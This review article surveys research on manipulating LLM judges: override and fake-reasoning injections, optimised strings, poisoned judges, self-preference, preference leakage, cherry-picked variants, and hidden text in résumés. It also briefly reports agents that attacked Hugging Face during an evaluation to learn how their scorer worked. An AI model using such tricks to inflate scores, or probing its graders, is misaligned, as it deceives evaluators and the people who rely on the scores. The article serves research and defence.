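Zhao, Liu and colleagues also trained judges to reject empty responses. They started with 160,000 examples from earlier work, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. They picked 20,000 at random, had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution for each, and kept only the first sentence. These sentences usually restate the task, so the researchers labelled them all NO. They added these examples to the original set, excluded any overlap with their ten test responses, and trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on the combined set.

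The smaller judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average, and the 32-billion-parameter version accepted 0.8%. Training on so many rejections didn't make them reject too much. Master-RM-7B agreed with people as closely as GPT-4o did, with a kappa of 0.90.

The 20,000 empty answers added to the training data account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, the same 7-billion-parameter model trained on the original 160,000 examples alone, accepted empty answers 1.1% of the time on average, down from 12.6% for the untrained model. Most of the reduction therefore came from ordinary training in comparing answers with references. Adding the empty answers mainly removed the worst remaining cases, where the rate had reached 11.5%.

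Training as a judge doesn't guarantee this result. General-Verifier, also a specialised judge, accepted one opening phrase on 87% of the AIME questions. Master-RM's training covers only the openings of answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues leave phrases that tend to come at the end, such as a claim to have checked the result, for later work.

### Fifteen attacks on the same judges

The experiments described so far each studied one or two kinds of attack. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, built a test system called RobustJudge to compare 15 attacks and eight defences. The eight tasks were translating and summarising text; translating, writing and summarising code; logical reasoning; mathematics; and recalling facts. The 13 judges, one of them in two sizes, included GPT-4o, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, several small open models, models trained specifically for judging,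 and Alibaba's PAI-Judge. They did not test every judge against every attack on every task.

The researchers wrote eight of the attacks by hand. Some are instructions to the judge to ignore its criteria, some are written to look as if the judging is already finished, and "fake reasoning" supplies a favourable assessment for the judge to adopt. The "combined attack" uses several of these together. The other seven attacks use automatic search. In one, PAIR, a second model repeatedly rewrites the text in response to the judge's scores.

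An attack may change the quality of an answer as well as its score, so Li and colleagues subtract the change in quality. For each answer they calculate:

d = 0.1 × (s_after − s_before) − (e_after − e_before)

where s is the judge's score out of 10 and e is a separate automatic measure of quality between 0 and 1. They count an attack as successful when d is above zero.

This definition can count an attack as a success even when it doesn't raise the judge's score. Suppose the judge gives a translation 6 both before and after an attack, but the added text lowers the automatic measure from 0.80 to 0.70. Then d = 0 − (−0.10) = 0.10, which counts as a success. Failing to penalise the added text is a fault in the judge, but a much less serious one than awarding a 9.

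The measure for pairwise judging is how often the judge fails to choose the reference answer over the attacked one, across both orders. It doesn't subtract the mistakes the judge would make anyway, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have a 50% failure rate.

This makes the headline results look less dramatic. The combined attack was the strongest on translation, with a success rate of 94.6% when the judge scored one answer and 51.1% when it compared two. Both figures are averages over four judges. Fake reasoning was the second strongest of the handwritten attacks. Searches that need access to the judge's parameters did poorly, and on average d was negative for all four judges. A few crude handwritten paragraphs worked better, but Li and colleagues limited the number of search steps, so an attacker who could run more steps might get better results from searching.

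Open-ended tasks were the most vulnerable. In pairwise tests with three attacks, success rates were between 61.7% and 74.0% for summarising text, summarising code and writing code, but about 30% for reasoning, mathematics and factual recall, where an answer is more clearly right or wrong. Success rates varied as much between judges as between tasks. On mathematics, the attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0% against Mistral-7B.

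Li and colleagues also increased the number of candidates from two to ten, using one judge and two summarising tasks. The attacked answer came first less often in larger groups, with the biggest drop between two candidates and three. Chance explains some of this, because a judge that picks at random chooses a given answer half the time from two and a third of the time from three. An employer who shortlists twenty people would get less protection from a large pool than these figures suggest, since the attacker only has to finish in the top twenty.

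### The judge's prompt and the judge's model

The wording of the judge's instructions made a surprising difference to how often attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues tested three existing prompts on translation, using four open judges. They then built a fourth prompt by coordinate ascent, which changes one part of the prompt at a time and keeps the version that resists attack best. The parts included the judge's role, the criteria, the demand for an explanation, and whether the judge must write its own answer first. The table gives the average pairwise attack success over three handwritten attacks.

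| Judge | Plain prompt | Arena-Hard prompt | Google Vertex prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.0% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 61.7% | 44.3% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 1.1% | 42.8% | 1.1% |

The Arena-Hard prompt was the best of the three existing prompts for Llama 3.1 and OpenChat and the worst for Mistral and Qwen, so a prompt that protects one model may not protect its replacement.

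The prompt that Li and colleagues optimised did much better for Mistral and Qwen, but for OpenChat, the model they used to develop it, the Arena-Hard prompt they started from was better. Their figures therefore don't support their claim that the optimised prompt consistently outperforms the others. They had tuned it against a single attack on translation from Chinese to English. For OpenChat, the success rate of that attack, averaged over six language directions, rose from 3.3% with the Arena-Hard prompt to 14.2% with the optimised one.

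No type of model was reliably safer. In a test of ten judges against seven attacks, attack success rates averaged 75.6% for general models and 75.5% for models trained as judges. JudgeLM-13B had the lowest average, at 62.3%, but its rate ranged from 26.7% to 95.8% depending on the attack. Attacks succeeded more often on average against GPT-5 (82.8%) than against GPT-4o (71.3%).

GPT-5's high rate shows why the definition of success matters. Its average d was only 0.118, equivalent to about 1.2 points out of 10, so most of the attacks that counted as successes had small effects. The problem was more serious for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. An attack that told it to ignore its context succeeded in 99.7% of cases, with an average d of 0.86, which corresponds to a rise of more than eight points if the quality measure stayed level.

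### Breaking up words, and asking a second model

An operator can also alter the submitted text before the judge reads it. Re-tokenisation reduced attack success the most of the eight defences that Li and colleagues tested. Language models usually read a common word as one token and a rare word as several. Re-tokenisation splits some words at random into smaller pieces, leaving the most frequent ones whole, which disrupts attacks that depend on an exact sequence of tokens. It needs no extra model call.

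Re-tokenisation also affects honest text. The judges' scores for honest translations kept only 29.7% of their original value on the researchers' measure. Splitting words can also be used as an attack. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, inserting emojis into words breaks up their tokens and makes it harder for a judge to recognise harmful content.

A separate LLM detector checks each submission before judging for text that tries to override the evaluation or insert instructions, and the operator rejects any submission it flags. This adds one model call per submission. The detector accepted only 66.7% of honest translations, and this share varied widely between the six language directions (a standard deviation of 30 points).

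Two other detectors measure perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of N tokens it is:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A string of random-looking tokens should stand out. The simple version of this check calculates one value for the whole text, and the windowed version calculates one for each part, so that a long normal text can't mask a short strange passage. The remaining defences only add wording or markers to the prompt. They put the submission between delimiters, repeat the task before and after it, warn the judge about manipulation, or, in an adaptation of StruQ, separate trusted from untrusted text with reserved markers.

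Li and colleagues compared all eight defences on translation. For the three detectors, they measure honest use as the share of honest submissions accepted, and for the other five, as how well the defence preserves the judge's normal scores. Their measure of overall harm is the average of the remaining attack success and the honest use lost. The first row is not in their comparison, but it follows from their figures because an undefended judge loses no honest use.

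| Defence | Attack success remaining | Honest use preserved | Combined harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% | 29.9% |
| Re-tokenisation | 16.8% | 29.7% | 43.6% |
| Windowed perplexity | 21.7% | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| Separate LLM detector | 27.3% | 66.7% | 30.3% |
| Perplexity | 27.7% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| StruQ-style markers | 59.8% | 84.1% | 37.9% |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% | 33.9% |
| Warning in the instructions | 61.8% | 93.0% | 34.4% |
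| Reminders before and after | 63.8% | 92.2% | 35.8% |

By this measure, doing nothing was about as good as the best defence. The equal weighting is arbitrary, and an operator who fears manipulation more than false alarms would choose differently. Still, it is hard to recommend any of these methods as a routine filter. If ten of 1,000 job applicants attempt an attack, a detector that rejects a third of honest submissions would turn away 330 honest applicants to stop at most ten dishonest ones.

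Delimiters, warnings and reminders did not make the judge safer, and the slight increases in attack success are within the noise. We would expect this from David C's argument about prompt injection. The adapted StruQ method lowered attack success by 6.5 points from its own baseline, but the standard deviation was 8.7, so its benefit is uncertain too.

Two experiments show the trade-off in choosing a threshold for a perplexity filter. Zheng and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity found in GPT-4's genuine outputs, so that the filter would reject none of them, but it also let through the null model's forged layout, which won 76.8% of comparisons. Li and colleagues' filters stopped many more attacks but rejected more than half of the honest translations.

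Detectors that look for commands also miss attacks that contain none, such as a blank space or an opening phrase. For these attacks, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes checking whether several judges reach the same verdict. For the same reason, a detector built for résumé files may look for invisible text instead of suspicious wording.

Li and colleagues did not test attackers who know which defence is in place and adapt to it. On a public benchmark, where anyone can study the procedure, attacks would therefore probably succeed more often than the table shows.

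### The test on PAI-Judge

PAI-Judge is the only commercial judging service in these experiments. Li and colleagues tested the standard service and a version called PAI-Judge-Plus, but could not see the service's prompt or defences. It returns scores from 0 to 10 for accuracy, fluency, consistency, relevance and helpfulness, with an overall score.

Five conventional handwritten attacks and the ordinary version of PAIR failed on the service. The researchers then ran a search designed for the platform, in which Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly rewrote a flawed answer in response to the scores without correcting its errors. This didn't raise the scores reliably either. Finally, they added long, repetitive and irrelevant text to the end of the rewritten answer.

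As the ending grew, the average of the five scores on the standard service then moved up and down between about 3 and 8. PAI-Judge-Plus was even less stable. Its average subscore was close to 9 when the input was about 610 characters long, but its overall score dropped to about 1 at 1,005 characters and again at 1,585. At 2,000 characters, both services gave overall scores of about 8.

This evidence is weaker than the summary by Al Masoud and colleagues suggests, because Li and colleagues describe it as a case study of a single example. It shows that a deployed judge can give a bad answer a high score, but not how often that happens. Because the pattern is irregular, an attacker would also have to try several lengths and keep the best. That is easy with a public service that returns six scores for every attempt, but it would be much harder for a job applicant who gets one attempt and never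 sees the score. Li and colleagues told the PAI-Judge team about the weakness before they published.

### Optimised strings and poisoned judges

Earlier work assumed a more powerful attacker. JudgeDeceiver, which Shi and colleagues presented in 2024, was the first prompt injection against LLM judges to use mathematical optimisation, according to Al Masoud and colleagues. The attacker needs a model's parameters to calculate which changes to a string of tokens would make the desired verdict more likely. This is practical against an open model. Against a closed one, the attacker has to develop the string on another model and hope that it transfers, but Li and colleagues found that strings found this way transferred badly.

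In BadJudge, a poisoning experiment by Tong and colleagues, the weakness is in the judge's parameters. Cleaning the submissions may not help, because the attacker chooses during training what the judge will respond to, and it can be something that looks harmless. An operator who downloads a ready-made judge therefore has to trust whoever trained it.

### Evidence from the models of 2026

A limited search found no repeat of the null-model or one-token experiments on the leading models of 2026. The published rates are for models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, so they are not estimates for current judges. Some newer papers also use old models. For example, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports success rates of 25–46% for four attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

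The closest thing to a replication is *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which takes weaknesses others had already published, including the one-token responses, and examines which of them a model learns to exploit when it trains against a particular judge. This matters to anyone who uses a judge to supply rewards, because a weakness does no damage there if the model never learns to exploit it. It matters less for a benchmark, since a dishonest developer can read about the weakness and use it directly.

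*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tests newer models by having one model attack another over several turns, and one of the tasks is to get a paper accepted. In one successful attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a forged change to a reviewer's score that appeared in an author's reply to the reviewers. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker, it succeeded on this task in 47 of 60 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of 60 against GPT-5.4 and none of 60 against Claude Opus 4.6.

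Together with GPT-5.6's resistance to Subramanian's notes to the evaluator, this suggests that some recent models resist plain forgeries and commands much better than their predecessors did. It doesn't show that they are safe judges in general. The models ranked differently when the task in *Adaptive Adversaries* was to protect a password. Claude Opus 4.6 gave it away in 38 of 60 attempts, compared with 14 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

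## How developers can influence the grading of their own models

A developer often controls the conditions of its own model's test, so it can raise the score in ways that are less visible than the tricks of a null model. It can choose a judge that happens to favour its model, train the model on text that the judge generated, or build several variants and keep the one the judge scores highest. It can also leave a disappointing result out of the announcement. Developers do most of these things for ordinary reasons too, so an outsider can't easily tell a biased score from a fair one.

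### Judges that grade their own model

Self-preference is when a judge rates text from its own model higher than text of equal quality from another source. It is easy to overestimate, because when a strong model prefers its own answers to a weak model's, those answers may actually be better.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues suggested that models favour their own text because they recognise it. All three models they tested could pick out their own text more often than chance. When the researchers used further training to strengthen or weaken this ability, self-preference rose and fell with it. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Wataoka and colleagues attribute the effect to familiarity rather than recognition, because judges favour text with low perplexity.

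To separate bias from merit, researchers need to know which answer is better. In mathematics and coding they can check, as Chen and colleagues did in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025). They found that strong models favoured their own answers mostly because those answers were better. Summaries have no answer key, so researchers often rely on the verdicts of outside models. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports a manual check of 283 such verdicts.

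Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the bias as:

Bias = (1 − A) × I − A × (1 − L)

A is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. L is how often the judge chooses its own answer when it is better, and I is how often it chooses its own answer when it is worse. If A is 60%, L is 90% and I is 40%, the judge chooses its own answer in 70% of comparisons, but that answer is better in only 60%, so the bias is 10 points. Wrongly choosing its own answer adds 16 points, and wrongly rejecting it subtracts 6.

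Even when a judge wrongly prefers its own answer, the reason may not be that it wrote it. A judge's answers tend to be worse on questions that are hard for it, and on those questions it may be guessing which answer is better. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and had the judge choose again. If the judge in the example chose the substitute 36% of the time, only 4 of the 40 points would count as self-preference.

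They reran four earlier studies with this check, using 37,448 comparisons, and concluded that it explains away 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The table shows some of the individual results.

| Judge | Test | Judge chose its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
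| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The 89.6% figure makes self-preference look smaller than it is. It matches a plain average over 50 judge-dataset pairs. In about a third of them, the reduction exceeds 100% because the judge favoured the substitute more than its own answer. These cases offset others in which a large bias remained.

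The GPT-4 result casts doubt on the 2024 study, which used the same kind of news summaries. But some of the larger open models seem to favour their own answers. They were rarely wrong, so the evidence is limited (20 cases for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics) and the effect on a total score is modest. If a judge's own answer is worse in a tenth of comparisons, a bias of 20 percentage points in those cases adds 2 points to its overall win rate.

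*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) provides evidence of self-preference using a different method. Eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Seven of the eight still showed this bias without the scoring rubric. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names, the obvious safeguard, does very little. However, this method can't distinguish favouritism from a mistake that a model makes both when answering and when judging, such as giving a wrong dose and later approving it.

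Barring a model from grading its own output may not be enough, because a model can also favor the output of related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and found this preference in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. The same bias could help a job applicant who happens to write with the model the employer uses to screen résumés.

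### Training on the judge's answers

A developer can gain a similar advantage even when the judge generated none of the answers under test. Many developers train their models on synthetic data, which is text that another model generated. If the judge generated that text, the trained model (the student) may pick up habits that the judge scores highly.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines three ways the judge can be related to the model that generated the training data. They may be the same model, a developer may have made one from the other by training it further or training a new model on its outputs, or they may belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

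To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. Students with different teachers competed on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with the teachers as judges. For each student, the researchers calculated:

(W_own − W_avg) / W_avg

where W_own is the win rate that its own teacher gave it and W_avg is the average of the win rates from both teachers. The preference leakage score is the mean for the two students. If they are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of comparisons with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other.

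| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures only how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students. The near-zero score in the last row therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are fair, because both could be giving both students higher marks for the same habits. A developer that trained a model on GPT-4o's text and then presented Llama as an independent judge might keep its advantage.

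The researchers tested the other relationships with Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relationship between judge and author of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author trained on the judge's text, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Author trained on the judge's text, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, older versions | 2.8% |

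In the second and third rows, a student of the judge wrote the training data for another student. The preference was almost as strong after this extra generation. This is worrying because an outsider would have to trace the data back two steps to find the connection, and developers seldom disclose even one.

The leakage score depended heavily on how the student learned. It was 5.2% when the student learned only from the teachers' choices between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when it was just shown a few of the teacher's answers in its prompt. In mixed training data, leakage grew with the share of synthetic text, and the researchers found no safe threshold.

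Recognition seems an unlikely explanation, because the judges identified their students' answers only about as well as chance, although a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of the three teachers was behind an answer 82.4% of the time. Style and formatting seem to matter more. The score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when a separate model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when the formatting was removed.

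There is less evidence of an effect on real leaderboards. Li, Sun and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, with a ranking based on human votes. Three Vicuna models, which they treat as student models of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval. Three models are too few to rule out other causes.

### Keeping the best of ten

Developers often finish with several versions of a model and have to pick one. Suppose a developer has ten versions, each with a true score of 70, and the judge's score for each includes a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores would on average be about 73.1. If the developer announces that score, it is reporting a score the judge really gave, but one that is about 3.1 points too high.

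If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected best score is:

E[best] = μ + σ × m_N

where μ is the true score, σ the standard deviation of the error and m_N the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten variants m_N is 1.54, which gives 2 × 1.54 = 3.1 points. The excess is 1.1 points for two variants and 4.5 for fifty.

A fresh test set reveals the inflation because the winner's luck doesn't carry over to new questions, and its expected score is 70 again. The new score is in effect an eleventh draw from the same distribution, so it has a one in eleven chance of exceeding the published one.

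New questions won't reveal a judge's bias. If the judge overrates the winner because it favors bullet points, it will probably do so again on the new set. A second judge can reveal the error if it has different biases. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the winner keeps on average ρ × 3.1 points of its unearned lead under the second judge, or about 1.5 points when ρ is 0.5. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could be a poor pair because their errors may be correlated.

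Choosing by score is still sensible when the variants differ in quality. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's score would on average be 3.4 points above the group mean, and about 0.7 of those points would be real. The developer would be right to release the winner, but advertising its winning score would be wrong because that score would probably overstate the model's quality.

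### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Using human graders doesn't prevent this kind of selection. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from the results of pairwise contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied data from two million of these contests. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could withhold the scores of variants they didn't release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

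To see how much selection could raise a rating, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site. One received a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers also ran a simulation, but they report its results inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty.

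The site's operator, Arena, disputed much of this. It said the size of the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. By its own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It also said that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that private testing helps developers find their best model. Arena attributed the gap between the identical copies to statistical noise because their confidence intervals overlapped.

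That last point is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that keeps the higher of two scores is exploiting this noise. Arena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. New votes work like the fresh test set in the ten-variant example, although they arrive only after the developer has announced its ranking. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated on April 30, 2026, still allows private testing of several variants. Arena now marks the resulting score as preliminary until it has collected enough votes after the public release.

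New votes are a fair check only if people vote on the model that the public will get. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly released version to the site.

Singh and colleagues also showed that developers can gain from training on Arena data. When they raised its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that the result is weak evidence about human voting because Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, but this makes the result more relevant to concerns about LLM judges.

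Testing many variants and reporting only the best is probably easier to hide with an LLM judge than on Chatbot Arena. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes before it treats a variant's rating as stable, and it knows how many variants each developer has tested. A developer that runs a public benchmark on its own computers can score hundreds of variants and leave no outside record. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score permanently and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Both rules would be hard to enforce on tests that developers run themselves.

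### Telling the judge what depends on its verdict

A developer that writes the judge's instructions might also sway the judge by mentioning the consequences of a bad score. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) call this "stakes signaling" in *Context Over Content*. They had three open models (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) label the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four system prompts. The responses ranged from safe answers and refusals to plainly harmful text. One prompt did not mention consequences. Each of the others included one: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent removal from service, or high scores would bring the model to millions of users.

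The judges generally became more lenient. In the result the researchers highlight, DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% of subtly harmful HarmBench responses unsafe without the extra context, but only 23.3% with a prompt in which high scores meant wide deployment. The researchers had expected this prompt to make the judges stricter.

Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge and the prompt, but the effect appears smaller in their detailed results. Across the 72 combinations of judge, prompt and type of response on the two safety benchmarks, the plain average is a fall of 1.6 points, with 2.7 on HarmBench and only 0.5 on WildGuard. The judges became more lenient in 46 combinations and stricter in 16. They did not change in the other 10, which the researchers counted as lenient in their significance test.

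Some of the leniency was an improvement, because Qwen2.5-72B wrongly labelled 10.0% of the safe HarmBench answers unsafe under the neutral prompt but only 7.3% under each of the other prompts.

It is also uncertain whether the stakes themselves caused the shift. The neutral prompt was a single short sentence, while the others added a passage marked as important. The researchers didn't test an equally prominent passage about something irrelevant, so any prominent added text might have changed the verdicts. This is more plausible because threats and rewards both led to leniency.

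A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so reading that reasoning would not have revealed the effect, whatever its cause. Gupta and colleagues didn't test any proprietary models, so the size of the effect on the leading judges is unknown. Operators can easily avoid the risk by leaving the consequences out of the prompt.

The model under test may also try to find out how it is graded. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked.

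## Hidden text in résumés: evidence from nearly 200,000 files

A job applicant has much less influence over a judge than a developer testing its own model does, because the applicant controls only the uploaded file. But that file can contain hidden text that people won't see when they read the page. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruiting platform hireEZ and found hidden text in about 1% of them. They did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone get an interview.

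### The files and the two detectors

The résumés came from two collections, and hireEZ removed names and contact details from both. The Applicant Match collection has 83,277 résumés, sampled between July 2024 and November 2025 from a system that matches candidates to jobs. The other 113,405 came from several employers' applicant tracking systems (ATS), the software that stores and sorts applications, and date from July 2019 to December 2025.

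An applicant can hide text in a PDF by giving it the same colour as the background, shrinking it to about one point, placing it outside the page or behind another element, or putting it in a layer that text extraction reads but the screen doesn't display. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that look for signs that text has been hidden.

The Hybrid Cascade Detector (HCD) begins with four rules that run without a language model. They pick out text that:

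- is smaller than 4 points;
- is within 15 units of the background colour, measured as the distance √(ΔR² + ΔG² + ΔB²) between their red, green and blue values, each from 0 to 255;
- barely varies in brightness from its surroundings (a standard deviation below 3.0);
- leaves ink on less than 1.5% of the area it occupies.

The colour rule catches off-white text with red, green and blue values of 250 on a white page, because it is 8.7 units from the background. It misses very pale grey text with values of 240, which is 26 units away, though another rule might catch it. About 2% of résumés contain a passage caught by at least one rule. GPT-5 then reads only those passages and classifies each as a deliberate attempt to manipulate screening or an accident of formatting. One passage classified as deliberate is enough to flag the résumé.

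The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer (VDA) compares what a person sees with what the software reads. It turns each page into an image, extracts the text separately, and gives both to GPT-5, which looks for extracted text that is missing from the images. This could catch hiding methods that no existing rule covers, but GPT-5 sometimes flags visible text as hidden, especially in long documents.

| Detector | Precision | Time per résumé | Cost per résumé | Cost for 200,000 |
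|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCD | 86.1% | 1.35 seconds | $0.0001 | $20 |
| VDA | 92.7% | 24.82 seconds | $0.0134 | $2,680 |

Precision is the share of flagged files that are manipulated. Zhang and colleagues used HCD for their main count because it is much cheaper than VDA. The saving matters less to a single employer, which could run VDA on 1,000 applications for $13.40.

### Whether 1% is a lower bound

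HCD flagged 993 résumés in the Applicant Match collection (1.19%) and 1,037 in the ATS collection (0.91%). Zhang and colleagues call these figures conservative lower bounds, but their validation doesn't establish this. They compared the detectors on 62,029 Applicant Match résumés that both had processed, then reviewed some of the results by hand. The last column applies the rate from that review to the whole group.

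| Result | Résumés | Reviewed | Manipulated, among those reviewed | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 | 517 |
| Only HCD flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 | 166 |
| Only VDA flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 | Unknown |

HCD flagged 793 résumés, about 69 more than the roughly 724 known cases, because it wrongly flagged about 110 honest résumés and missed the 41 manipulated ones that only VDA found. HCD's count is a lower bound on the number of manipulated résumés only if both detectors missed at least 69 more, or about one in 880 of the files that neither flagged.

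The audit of 100 unflagged résumés is too small to settle this. If one in 880 did contain hidden text, a random sample of 100 would include none about 89% of the time. A clean sample also can't exclude a much higher rate. The usual 95% limit on the share missed, m, comes from:

(1 − m)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3%

Three per cent of 61,151 is about 1,800 résumés, so the validation is compatible with a true prevalence from 1.2% to about 4% in these files. "About 1%" is still a reasonable estimate from the known cases, but it isn't a minimum.

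The comparison also leaves out a quarter of the Applicant Match collection, mostly because VDA timed out. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to unusually long files, such as those over 20 pages, but a quarter seems too large a share for that explanation. They did not validate the ATS results by hand in the same way. If HCD wrongly flags 0.18% of honest résumés there, as it did in the comparison, then in years when it flagged 0.7% of résumés, about a quarter of those flags would be false alarms.

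Even a correct detection doesn't show who hid the text. The reviewers judged intent from the content alone. In *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025), Max Leaming of the staffing firm ManpowerGroup says that recruiters or services that send out résumés might be adding it. Some recruiters earn money when their candidates succeed. An employer that automatically rejects flagged applicants could therefore punish people who don't know their résumé contains hidden text.

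### When nearly every file is honest

At a prevalence of 1%, a detector that catches most manipulated résumés can still be useless. Its precision depends on the prevalence π, its recall r (the share of manipulated files it flags) and its false alarm rate f (the share of honest files it flags):

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of them manipulated. The counts in the last two columns follow from the published precision and recall.

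| Detector | Precision | Recall | Manipulated résumés flagged | Honest résumés flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 0.9% | 87% | 87 | About 9,580 |
| PromptArmor | 58.3% | 7% | 7 | 5 |
| PromptGuard | 45.5% | 5% | 5 | 6 |

DataSentinel had a recall of 87%, but it flagged roughly 9,670 files to achieve that. Flagging every résumé would have given a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%, slightly better than DataSentinel's on both measures.

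PromptArmor and PromptGuard raised few false alarms but missed almost all the hidden text. They are designed to detect commands, and most hidden text in résumés contains none. If the test files had the same mix as the rest of the Applicant Match collection, only nine or ten of the 100 contained a command, so PromptArmor's seven detections and PromptGuard's five may be respectable for that task.

The comparison can't rank HCD and VDA against the others, because the 100 manipulated files were ones that both had already flagged. The earlier validation is a fairer test of HCD, which caught about 94% of the known cases and wrongly flagged 0.18% of honest files. In a pool of 10,000 with 100 manipulated résumés, this would mean about 94 correct flags and 18 false ones. If only ten were manipulated, there would be about nine correct flags and still about 18 false ones, so precision would fall to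 about a third. An employer therefore can't assume that a detector's published precision will hold for its own applicants.

### More keywords than commands

An LLM sorted the hidden passages by type. Data injection, meaning hidden content without a command, accounted for 90.5% of the manipulated résumés in the Applicant Match collection and 95.7% in the ATS collection. This content was most often skills, but it also included invented experience, extra certifications, and requirements copied word for word from the job advert.

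That leaves about 140 résumés with a hidden command, or one in 1,400. Press reports often miss this distinction. Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026) reported that at least 1% of the résumés contained hidden instructions, about 14 times the real share. *Des candidats cachent des instructions dans leur CV pour piéger les IA*, from the French site Clubic, described the 90% as subtler prompts, such as a request to praise the candidate, but such a request is also a command.

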